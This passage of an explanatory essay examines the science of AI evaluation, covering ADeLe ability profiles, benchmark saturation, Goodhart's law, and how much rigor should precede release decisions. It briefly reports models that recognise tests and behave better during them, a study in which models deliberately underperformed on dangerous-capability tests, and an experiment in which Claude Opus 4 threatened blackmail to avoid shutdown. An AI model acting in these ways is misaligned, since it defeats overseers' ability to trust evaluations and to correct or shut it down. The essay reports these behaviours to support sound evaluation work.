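| The six most useful of these 19 features | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The item's text, read by a language model trained for this purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
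| The item's text, summarized by standard word statistics | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than the specially trained language model, but they took far less computation to use once the items were rated. Training took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a specialized chip for the language model. On new benchmarks, the ratings had a clear advantage, and their predicted probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the language model.

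Predictions on new benchmarks scored 0.70 when they used only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. All of ADeLe's demand ratings together raised this by only 0.05, and six features gave almost the same gain. Much of ADeLe's predictive power therefore seems to come from knowing which questions are harder, which doesn't require 18 separate scales.

Predictions were also weaker for some of the models that matter most. For GPT-4o, the score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the collection has too few items that challenge strong models. If so, the problem will be worse for late-2026 models, which are several generations newer.

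Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The 88% figure appears to be the 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not an accuracy and was measured on familiar tasks.

### What common benchmarks demand

The ratings are also useful without any predictions, because they show what a benchmark requires. Zhou and colleagues look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover only a narrow range of the demand it claims to measure, and it lacks specificity if success also depends heavily on other demands. (These are not the medical meanings of the two words.)

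They found both faults in widely used tests. Questions from a Chinese civil service exam, which are supposed to measure logical reasoning, also require considerable ability in most of the other dimensions. TimeQA and two other tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range that they may not detect improvement. Across the whole collection, most items require no understanding of other minds and no spatial reasoning, so a high average score is little evidence of either ability.

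The supplement to the *Nature* paper applies the rubrics to the dispute over whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 solves nearly all of GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. It scores 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the harder half. Someone could cite the first result as evidence that the model can reason and the last as evidence that it can't. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is better to ask how much reasoning the model can do. Most of the easier OlymMATH problems require reasoning at around level 3, while more of the harder ones require level 4.

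This probably explains part of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. The model's odds of success fell by a factor of about ten between the two halves, whereas a one-level difference would change them by a factor of 2.7 in the Rasch formula. Either success falls unusually steeply at this point, or other demands also rose. The ratings partly support the second explanation, because the harder problems are also somewhat longer and less typical, and require solvers to monitor their own thinking more.

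### Can a language model rate the demands?

ADeLe depends on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample of items and then agreed on a common rating for each. GPT-4o's agreement with these ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The people had agreed with one another about as closely before they conferred (0.83).

The results also don't depend on one annotator. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human ratings nearly as well as GPT-4o did, and its ratings led to similar predictions. A much smaller Llama model was somewhat worse on both counts. Shuffling the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions hardly changed GPT-4o's ratings.

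Individual ratings can still be badly wrong. The human raters gave a question about the results of fertilization a 0 for knowledge of applied science, presumably because it is basic biology, but GPT-4o gave it a 4. An error like this could put the item on the wrong part of a model's curve.

GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models tested, so it might misjudge the same questions it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.06 between its rating errors and its wrong answers. But the correlations for individual demands ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, and positive and negative ones cancel out in the average.

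Accurate predictions can't show whether the ratings measure the abilities they are named after. If GPT-4o gave high "logical reasoning" ratings to any question that looked hard for a language model, the ratings would predict failure well without measuring logical reasoning. The comparison with human raters is better evidence on this point, although it involved only five people.

### What does level 4 mean?

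ADeLe's levels refer to human difficulty. Zhou and colleagues define an item as being at level *l* if a group of 10ˡ people has about a 95% chance of including at least one who can answer it. If a share *p* of people can answer the item, then

1 − (1 − p)^(10ˡ) = 0.95

At level 1, the group has 10 people and *p* is about 26%. At higher levels, *p* is close to 3 divided by the group size, so about 3% of people can answer a level 2 item and about 1 in 3,300 can answer a level 4 item.

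The examples don't always fit this definition. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test is whether a child knows that Sally will look in the basket. The preprint suggests that this may be a level 4 item for understanding other minds, yet most children can answer it by the age of about five, so either the example or the definition must be wrong.

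How hard people find an item may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, as the weak relation between expert labels and model results on GPQA-Diamond suggested. But ADeLe reports that its levels do predict failure. For 17 of the 18 demands, success rates fell as the level rose on items where no other demand was higher. Spatial reasoning was the exception, perhaps because so few items require it.

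The scale is least certain at the top. The items stop at level 5, where the strongest models still succeed fairly often, so the testers must extend the curve beyond their data. They assume that every model fails at level 20 and give this assumed point half of the total weight when they fit the curve. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of rubrics for harder items so that old ratings can stay the same.

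### Are there really 18 abilities?

Hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once. In the ADeLe collection, the demand for forming new concepts and abstractions correlated above 0.8 with two other demands. Selecting items in step 3 reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it, because the selection allows ties between demands. A question at level 4 for both logic and natural science counts toward both curves, so failing it lowers both ability scores even if the model lacked only one of the abilities.

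For this reason, an ability score depends partly on the choice of items. Repeating the same items doesn't change it, as in the Llama example, but adding natural science questions that also require difficult logic could lower a model's natural science score. According to the supplement, the method depends on how the demands are correlated in the collection. Some scales also have little data. The curve for understanding other minds, for example, is based on only about 300 items.

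The best evidence for separate abilities comes from comparing different kinds of models. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step did better on logic and mathematics, even when they were small. If both kinds of scale measured only a general factor, the same models should have scored highest on both. This result partly separates reasoning from knowledge, which Desai and colleagues could not do by comparing benchmark rankings.

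It doesn't show that 18 is the right number. Six features predicted success almost as well as all 19. The most useful ones differed between model families, though, so a short list chosen for today's models might not suit the next generation. Every taxonomy also reflects a culture's ideas about the mind, as acknowledged in the supplement.

### The case against "general" benchmarks

Critics of general measurement have a deeper objection that better rubrics would not remove. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticize the way researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward general ability. Every dataset contains specific items that someone chose. Calling a dataset general hides those choices, and a high score can then lead people to use a model for work the dataset never covered. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant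 Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the practice is "ultimately dangerous and deceptive".

The 2025 paper extends the argument to AI agents in companies. It compares many benchmarks to professional certification exams, which may measure how well someone takes tests rather than how well they do the job. A job may require using several tools in sequence, making decisions with incomplete information, and finishing the task.

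Zhou and colleagues agree with much of this. Their ratings show that many benchmarks don't measure what their developers claim, and they reject average accuracy as a measure of ability. But their collection is open to the same criticism. MMLU-Pro and AGIEval, two sets of exam-style questions, supply almost half of the items, according to the task list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The "new benchmarks" in the prediction experiment are more text questions of broadly similar kinds. Predicting performance on them doesn't show that the method can predict how an agent will handle a week of insurance claims, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that few of their benchmarks involve this kind of interaction.

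The strongest reply from those who favor measuring general capabilities is that people generalize from test scores anyway. A company that sees a model's score on a medical exam will form some view of how the model would do in its clinic. ADeLe makes that inference explicit, so researchers can check it against results and see where it fails. Warning the company not to generalize doesn't help it predict how the model will do on a task it hasn't tested.

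### Can tests drawn from real work avoid the problem?

Items from real jobs make a test more relevant, but the grading has to be realistic too. SWE-bench Verified takes its items from real software projects, but its automated tests pass many fixes that maintainers would reject. Expert review, which Kirgis and colleagues used to grade their agents' papers, is closer to how people judge such work but takes much more effort per item.

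Sampling tasks from a job also requires a list of the job's tasks and how often each comes up. The insurer had its records, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose assistant whose users keep finding new uses for it. A test can include tasks from dozens of occupations and still give a misleading average if it omits common tasks or gives rare ones too much weight.

Supporters of task-based evaluation can reply that this is a reason to draw narrower conclusions. The insurer doesn't need to know how its model would do in other occupations. It can also keep sampling claims after it starts using the model to notice when they change, which an ability profile based on last year's exam questions would not show.

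### Which uses favor which approach?

For a buyer with one well-defined job, testing a model on a sample of that work is usually better than measuring its general capabilities. If the model handles about 80% of cases correctly, grading 100 cases gives an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The estimate doesn't depend on a theory of ability or on a language model's ratings, and it reflects the peculiarities of the buyer's documents and customers.

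Ability profiles are more useful when the work varies too much to sample. A company that receives thousands of different requests a day could use predicted success to choose a model for each one, or to send a request to a person when every model is likely to fail. The average success rate can't help with this, because it is the same for every request. Developers can also use a profile to find out why a model fails, as with the medical calculation.

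Regulators of general-purpose models are in a harder position because they can't sample every use and a mistake could affect many people. They need some way to generalize, and could use ability profiles to decide where to look, then test the riskiest uses directly. But a profile describes only what a model can do, and a capable model may still tend to deceive its users or refuse to help them. Some researchers are trying to extend the method to such tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe in work on measuring them. In a forum post, *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's secondary authors argues that this could help with tests of alignment, but warns that he is probably biased.

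The two approaches can also check each other. The rubrics build on earlier work by Tolan and colleagues, who identified the abilities required by tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks. The insurer could rate its own claims with the rubrics, predict the model's success on each one, and compare the predictions with its experts' grades. If they matched, it could use the ratings to make a first estimate for pet insurance before it had any claims to sample. If they didn't, it would know the general scales miss something its work requires.

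## Can AI evaluation become a stable measurement science at all?

Evaluators need their findings to hold long enough to be useful, whether they rate the demands of test items or sample insurance claims. Some critics doubt that findings about AI can last that long, however careful the evaluators are. Economists, epidemiologists and educational testers also measure things that change or react to being measured, so their methods are a good check on the critics' arguments.

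### Models that outrun their tests

Validating a test takes months or years, and models can change greatly in that time. If evaluators can trust a test only after validating it, they will always rely on tests that no longer suit the latest models.

This happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI introduced it with 50 problems on 11 July 2025 and wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best model at the time scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

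The test changed in between. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The correction explains little of the rise in scores. Even if every correct answer to those 19 problems had been marked wrong in 2025, a score of 5% on all 50 would mean only about 8% on the other 31. Only three months after the correction, Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

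Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common saturation is. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the benchmarks, a range the researchers call high or very high saturation.

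That count depends heavily on how the researchers treated test size. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.47. With the full number of items, it would be almost zero. When the researchers tried the full number, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. The index can also be high when scores are low, for example if the best models all score 40%.

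Still, any fixed set of items will eventually become too easy to measure newer AI systems well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls the result a "benchmark treadmill". In the Rasch model, the information an item gives about a system's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success. This is highest, at 0.25, when the item's difficulty matches the system's ability and p is 50%. If the item is four logits too easy, p is 98% and the information falls to about 0.018, so testers need about 14 such items to learn as much as they would from one well-matched item.

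*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from SWE-bench creator Ofir Press to write questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. Such a test would last longer, but until models began to score above zero, it would be no better than a saturated test for comparing them. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models have mastered the task.

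Epidemiologists have a similar problem with influenza, which changes from year to year, so they estimate the vaccine's effectiveness again each season. They take patients with similar symptoms and compare vaccination rates among those who test positive for flu and those who test negative. The method of comparison is stable, but they expect the result to change. American estimates have ranged from 10% in 2004–05 to 60% in 2010–11.

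AI evaluators can also keep a procedure and replace the items. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems write their proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four systems solved none. Lean removes the need for an answer key, although someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into it. But a problem can't be reused once its proof is public, and few subjects outside mathematics have anything like Lean.

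Regularly checking scores against real outcomes is harder than renewing the tests. Flu researchers can do this every year because many people fall ill each winter and clinics record the cases. The trial of chatbots for patients was published about 16 months after data collection ended. Unless AI evaluators can collect outcomes routinely, they may be able to renew their tests quickly but not the evidence that the tests predict those outcomes.

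### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them to control the economy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, applies the better-known version of his law to AI: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Developers win customers and prestige with high scores, so if raising a score is easier than raising the ability behind it, scores will rise faster than ability.

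*The Benchmark Trap* gives two examples of how this can happen. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath to be created, had access to much of it, and agreed only verbally not to train on it. OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model.

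But a measure can stay useful after it becomes a target. The inflation rate has, even though many central banks have aimed for a fixed rate for decades. A central bank can't easily change the figure without changing actual prices, because a separate statistics office collects them. Without that separation, the measure can become unreliable. After Argentina's government took control of its price statistics in 2007, official inflation fell far below independent estimates.

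Educational testers use a second test to audit the first. The United States gives the National Assessment of Educational Progress to samples of pupils but reports no scores for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. If a state's scores rise much faster on its own test than on the national one, part of the rise probably comes from preparation for the state test.

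Epoch AI can run a similar check because it kept some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see, but 55% of the 20 it could not. Training on the visible problems should have produced the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had (52% compared with 42%). Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier test in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* also gave no sign of an advantage on problems OpenAI had seen, since five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among those it had not. With so few problems, though, the check could detect only a large advantage.

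Keeping a benchmark's problems secret doesn't prevent practice on similar ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but they studied only four private ones.

Practicing for a good test can also improve the ability it measures. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

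### When a model recognizes the test

A behavioral test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If they behave better when they recognize a test, good results may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 10% of real conversations of a certain kind. It recognizes 80% of test conversations as tests and never gives harmful advice in those. Testers will measure a rate of 2%. If they knew how often the model recognized the test, they could divide 2% by 0.2, the share of conversations it didn't recognize, and recover the true rate. If they believed it recognized only half of the conversations, they would estimate 4%. If it recognized all of them, testers would measure 0% whatever the true rate was.

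A recognition rate alone therefore does not measure the error. Testers also need to know whether and how the model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test.

Car regulators have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval process.

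Evaluators can compare a model's behavior in tests with records of real use, or build tests from real requests so that the model is less likely to recognize them as tests. But these methods work best for common behavior in models that people already use. They can't show before release that a model would never do something rare and dangerous, especially if the model might wait for an opportunity that no test reproduces.

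Tests of capability are less vulnerable, at least when the score is high. A model that proves an open conjecture has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. Low scores are harder to trust. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while keeping their general scores. The researchers also trained models to reach specific scores. The study shows that models can score below their ability, but not that they do so on their own initiative, because these models were following instructions or training.

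### No fixed setting and no list of tasks

The same model can get very different results when the harness or users change, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the trial of medical chatbots showed. So perhaps a model has no capability independent of the tools and people it works with.

The data can matter as much as the people. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. The classifier would therefore have been least useful for undiagnosed patients, who don't have drains yet and are the ones doctors most need it to identify.

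Epidemiologists accept this kind of dependence. The reproduction number of a disease is the average number of people each case infects. It depends on the pathogen, but also on how often people meet and how many of them are immune. Epidemiologists therefore keep the definition fixed and estimate the number for a particular population and period.

AI evaluators can report results for a named model, harness and group of users, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten models, five harnesses and four groups of users make 200 combinations. Evaluators can test a fraction of these and predict the rest, but only if the effects of model, harness and user group are mostly additive. The predictions will fail if each model works best with a different harness.

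A related argument is that nobody can list everything people might ask of a general-purpose assistant, so testers have no defined population of tasks to sample and a general success rate has no clear meaning.

Economists can't list everything people might buy either. To measure inflation, statistics offices survey what households have been buying and track the prices of a sample of those goods, called a basket. They update the basket as spending changes, every year in the United Kingdom, and link the price changes from one basket to the next, so the procedure stays stable while the goods change. The result reflects average spending in the recent past and may not match any particular family's costs.

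An AI company could do something similar with its records of requests, if it can protect users' privacy. For example, all requests to an assistant in September are a population that testers can sample. Outsiders would need access to the records to check the result, and the sample would soon go out of date.

Sampling ordinary requests will not find every danger, because attackers try unusual requests. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever could make it output several megabytes of its training data, some of it sensitive. No reasonable sample of everyday requests would have included that prompt. Aircraft engineers handle such risks by limiting where and how a plane may fly, so they need to test only certain speeds, temperatures and pressures. Developers can also limit an AI system's tools and users, but the range of text that someone might type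 is much harder to describe.

### Concepts that people dispute

Some disagreements about tests are disagreements about values. If people disagree about what safety or fairness requires, no experiment can show which definition is right. Eriksson and colleagues argue that benchmarks of such concepts give a false sense of certainty.

*The Benchmark Trap*, which is mainly about power, argues that well-funded institutions have the most influence over which definitions become standard. One of its examples is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that relies on Perspective, an automated service that scores how hateful or toxic a text is. Many researchers adopted those scores as the standard for toxicity despite known biases. Perspective is due to close, which shows how fragile a standard can be when it depends on one provider.

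Some definitions of fairness also conflict mathematically. Suppose an insurer's model detects 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones in each of two regions. Fraud makes up 5% of claims in the first region and 20% in the second. The model is fair by one definition, because its error rates are the same in both regions. But as in the medical example, only 49% of flagged claims in the first region are fraudulent, compared with 82% in the second, so a flagged customer in the first region is much more likely to be honest. Except in special cases, the insurer can't equalize both the error rates and the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, so it has to decide which matters more.

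Economists measure poverty even though people dispute what it is. The official American measure compares a family's income with a threshold based on the cost of food in the 1960s and updated for inflation. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median. If every income doubled while prices stayed the same, the American rate would fall and the European rate would not change. Each measure is reliable under its own definition of poverty, but can't show which definition is right.

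Evaluators can therefore measure fairness under one stated definition, or under several side by side, but someone still has to choose the definitions. *The Benchmark Trap* suggests that benchmarking may remain "irreparably problematic", but it calls for local and temporary standards that a wide range of people can help to set and challenge, rather than an end to evaluation.

### Standards that come too early

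One commenter on Apollo Research's post about a science of evals raised a different worry, that a field can have agreed methods and careful statistics and still be missing something basic.

Medical trials can measure a treatment's effect correctly without revealing what causes the disease. In the 1970s, good trials correctly showed that acid-reducing drugs healed peptic ulcers, though the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking them. In 1982, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified a bacterium that turned out to cause most of these ulcers, and doctors now treat it with antibiotics. Better statistics in the earlier trials would not have revealed the cause, because nobody was looking for it.

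AI evaluators could be in the same position, and early standards might make it worse. Eriksson and colleagues warn that popular benchmarks favor methods that already score well on them, so researchers have less reason to try others. Any science might be missing something, so this possibility doesn't mean that AI evaluation in particular will fail, but it is a reason to be careful about what to standardize. Rules for reporting uncertainty and publishing methods will probably remain useful if the theory changes, whereas an official list of "reasoning" benchmarks may not. Eriksson and colleagues similarly call for standard ways to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy, rather than standard benchmarks.

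### How much do the arguments rule out?

| Argument | What it rules out | What evaluators could keep stable |
|---|---|---|
| Models change too quickly | A permanent set of items | The procedure for replacing and linking items |
| Developers optimize for tests | Trust in scores that developers can influence cheaply | Independent testers and secret items |
| Models recognize tests | Proof of good behavior from tests alone, if recognition changes behavior | Comparisons between tests and real use |
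| Results depend on the setting | One score for a model in every setting | Defined combinations of model, harness and users |
| Nobody can list the tasks | A success rate for all possible uses | The method of sampling recent use |
| People dispute the concepts | A value-free measure of safety or fairness | Published definitions |
| The field may be missing something | Certainty that the standards are complete | Rules for reporting and revision |

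None of these arguments rules out a science of AI evaluation. The argument about recognition comes closest, because recognition could prevent behavioral tests from establishing one important kind of claim. Speed, setting, missing task lists and disputed concepts limit evaluators to measures that expire or apply only locally, as many measures in economics and epidemiology do.

The problem Goodhart's law describes comes partly from how AI evaluations are run now. Developers will always want high scores, but evaluations could be run without letting them fund the tests, see the problems or choose which version of a model to submit.

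## How much rigor should evaluations have before governments and companies act on them?

Independent testers and secret problems would make scores more trustworthy, but companies and governments are already acting on the scores they have. Weidinger and colleagues note that static benchmarks inform release decisions, procurement guidelines and policy debates. These decisions come much faster than validation. The trial of medical chatbots was published about 16 months after data collection ended. Outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

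SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had even less time with GPT-6 Astra. It agreed with OpenAI on five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment, but received only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Testers also have limited money. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that some agents cost tens of thousands of dollars to test on a single benchmark, not counting engineers' time. Money spent on validating one test is unavailable for risks that have no test. Testers therefore have to trade rigor against both speed and coverage, meaning the number of serious risks they test for.

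### The case for better tests first

Apollo Research prioritized rigor in its 2024 post about making evaluations "ready for law", arguing that results people don't trust can't support high-stakes decisions, in court or elsewhere. In other fields, manufacturers repeatedly bend even shoes to see when the material fails, and physicists sometimes accept a discovery only at five standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. Apollo asks whether evaluators could one day report with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 that a model is above a permitted threshold.

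A good test can also mislead policymakers. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. They want policymakers to ask what testers measured and whether it matches the claim.

Weak tests can discredit evaluation as a whole. In May 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most news coverage did not make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. In July, UK AISI criticized many tests of whether models scheme, or secretly do things people don't want, for relying on anecdotes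 and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, then claimed that AISI's report showed the method was flawed and designed to grab headlines.

Aengus Lynch, the lead author of the blackmail study, defended it in June, before UK AISI's report, as a deliberately shocking demonstration that would teach people about the risk. His defense comes close to putting coverage first, and it is partly right. A study can be rigorous enough to show that a model *can* resort to blackmail but far too weak to show how often it would do so in an office. Researchers can show the first with one case that others can reproduce, but for the second they need a sample of realistic situations and a comparison with cases in which the model has no reason to resort to blackmail.

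Rough tests can also be reassuring. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results far beyond the test setting. Yet he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond the task.

### What is a better test worth?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when to wait for a better test. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. On an arbitrary scale, releasing a dangerous model (a miss) does 100 units of harm, and holding back a harmless one (a false alarm) does 10.

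A quick test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, so it misses a fifth of dangerous models and flags a fifth of harmless ones. If the company follows the result, its expected loss is

0.20 × 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 × 10 = 4.0 + 1.6 = 5.6

A slow test with 95% sensitivity and specificity has an expected loss of 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, plus the loss from the delay. The company should therefore wait for the slow test if the loss from the delay is less than 4.2.

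Without a test, the company would lose 20 on average by releasing the model and 8 by holding it back. Even the quick test is clearly worth having. The answer depends on how large the loss from a miss is, as the table shows.

| Cost of a miss | Best choice without a test | Following the quick test | Following the slow test | Most that waiting for the slow test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 (release) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
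| 100 | 8 (hold back) | 5.6 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 8 (hold back) | 21.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 8 (hold back) | 41.6 | 10.4 | 0 |

When a miss costs 500, a company that follows the quick test does worse than one that simply holds the model back. When a miss costs 1,000, even the slow test isn't good enough. To see why, compare the two mistakes. Releasing the model makes sense only if

chance that it is dangerous < cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

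If a miss causes a loss of 100, release is justified only when the chance that the model is dangerous is below 10/110, or about 9%. That limit falls to about 2% for a loss of 500 and 1% for a loss of 1,000. A model that passes the quick test still has a 5.9% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.3% for one that passes the slow test. Either test can therefore justify release when the loss is 100, only the slow test can at 500, and neither can at 1,000, so higher stakes don't always make it more valuable to wait for the slow test.

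Rough tests are most useful when a company would otherwise release the model untested. Suppose missing a danger causes a loss of 500, but only 1% of models have that danger. The average loss is then 5 if the company releases without a test and about 3 if it follows the quick test. Now suppose the company has four such models, each with a different possible danger, and time for one slow test or four quick ones. In this case it does better to test all four quickly, with an average total loss of 11.9, than to test one slowly and release the other three untested, with an average total loss of 15.7.

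In practice, the calculation is weakened by treating each test's sensitivity as known, because testers have few confirmed cases of dangerous models from which to estimate it. A team that believes its quick test catches 80% of dangerous models may be wrong, and would find out only by validating the test.

The losses also fall on different people. If the company bears only a fifth of the harm from a miss, it will act as if that harm were 20, and waiting for the slow test will seem to be worth no more than 1.8, when it is worth 4.2 to everyone together. A company can therefore rationally choose the quick test when the public would be better off with the slow one.

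### Rigor in proportion to the risk

Another approach is to match the rigor to the stakes, since few decisions need the best possible test. INESIA, for example, advises running light tests first and a deeper study only if it seems worthwhile. The most detailed official version of this approach is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers models that pose systemic risks, such as those from biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks.

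Companies choose whether to sign the Code. They can also show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Signatories make these commitments about the full assessment before a release:

| Question about the test | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Is it sound? | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
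| Did the testers bring out the model's abilities? | Elicitation that at least matches what likely misusers could achieve, with the tools the model will have in use |
| Are the testers qualified? | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years of relevant work |
| Did they have enough time? | Enough to design, run and analyze the test, with at least 20 business days as the example for most risks |
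| Can the regulator check the result? | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| What if the test is wrong? | A safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, past errors and later improvements in the model |

This is more demanding than most practices described so far, but the appendix on evaluations sets no minimum level of validity or reproducibility. It requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which is a weak guarantee if the state of the art is poor. Anka Reuel, who was vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the Code, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

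The Code reduces the work in two ways. During development, signatories can use lighter tests that don't have to meet these conditions, and those results can trigger a full assessment. They can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error.

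This condition is hard to apply. If a new model were only as capable as the old one and their scores differed only by chance, it would still score higher on about half of the benchmarks. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it scored higher on none would be 1 in 1,024. Signatories therefore have to allow for some increases, and the Code lets them disregard small ones that don't materially raise the risk. On a benchmark with 500 items, though, a real improvement of two points is hard to tell from noise. The Code also calls for a wide safety margin here, which helps only if signatories allow for errors that raise a score as well as errors that hide an improvement.

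Other official guidance is less specific about decisions. NIST's 2026 guidance on benchmarks helps testers choose an error estimate that fits their claim. However, neither the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science nor the consensus that UK AISI published specifies how reliable a result must be before a government acts on it.

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US officials can require more rigorous evaluation without waiting for new laws, because existing law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already gives them the authority. They also want evaluation to continue after a system is in use. This makes a mistake in the first test less serious, because officials can correct it later. The exception is a model that developers have let people download, since nobody can take those copies back.

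### Acting on what a test can't rule out

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can act without a settled measurement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

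When a company says it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous, it is describing the evidence more than the model. In the example above, the company should hold a model back once the chance of danger passes 9%, or 1% if the loss from a miss is 1,000. It can reach that threshold long before it could prove the model is dangerous. A precautionary classification can therefore be right even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

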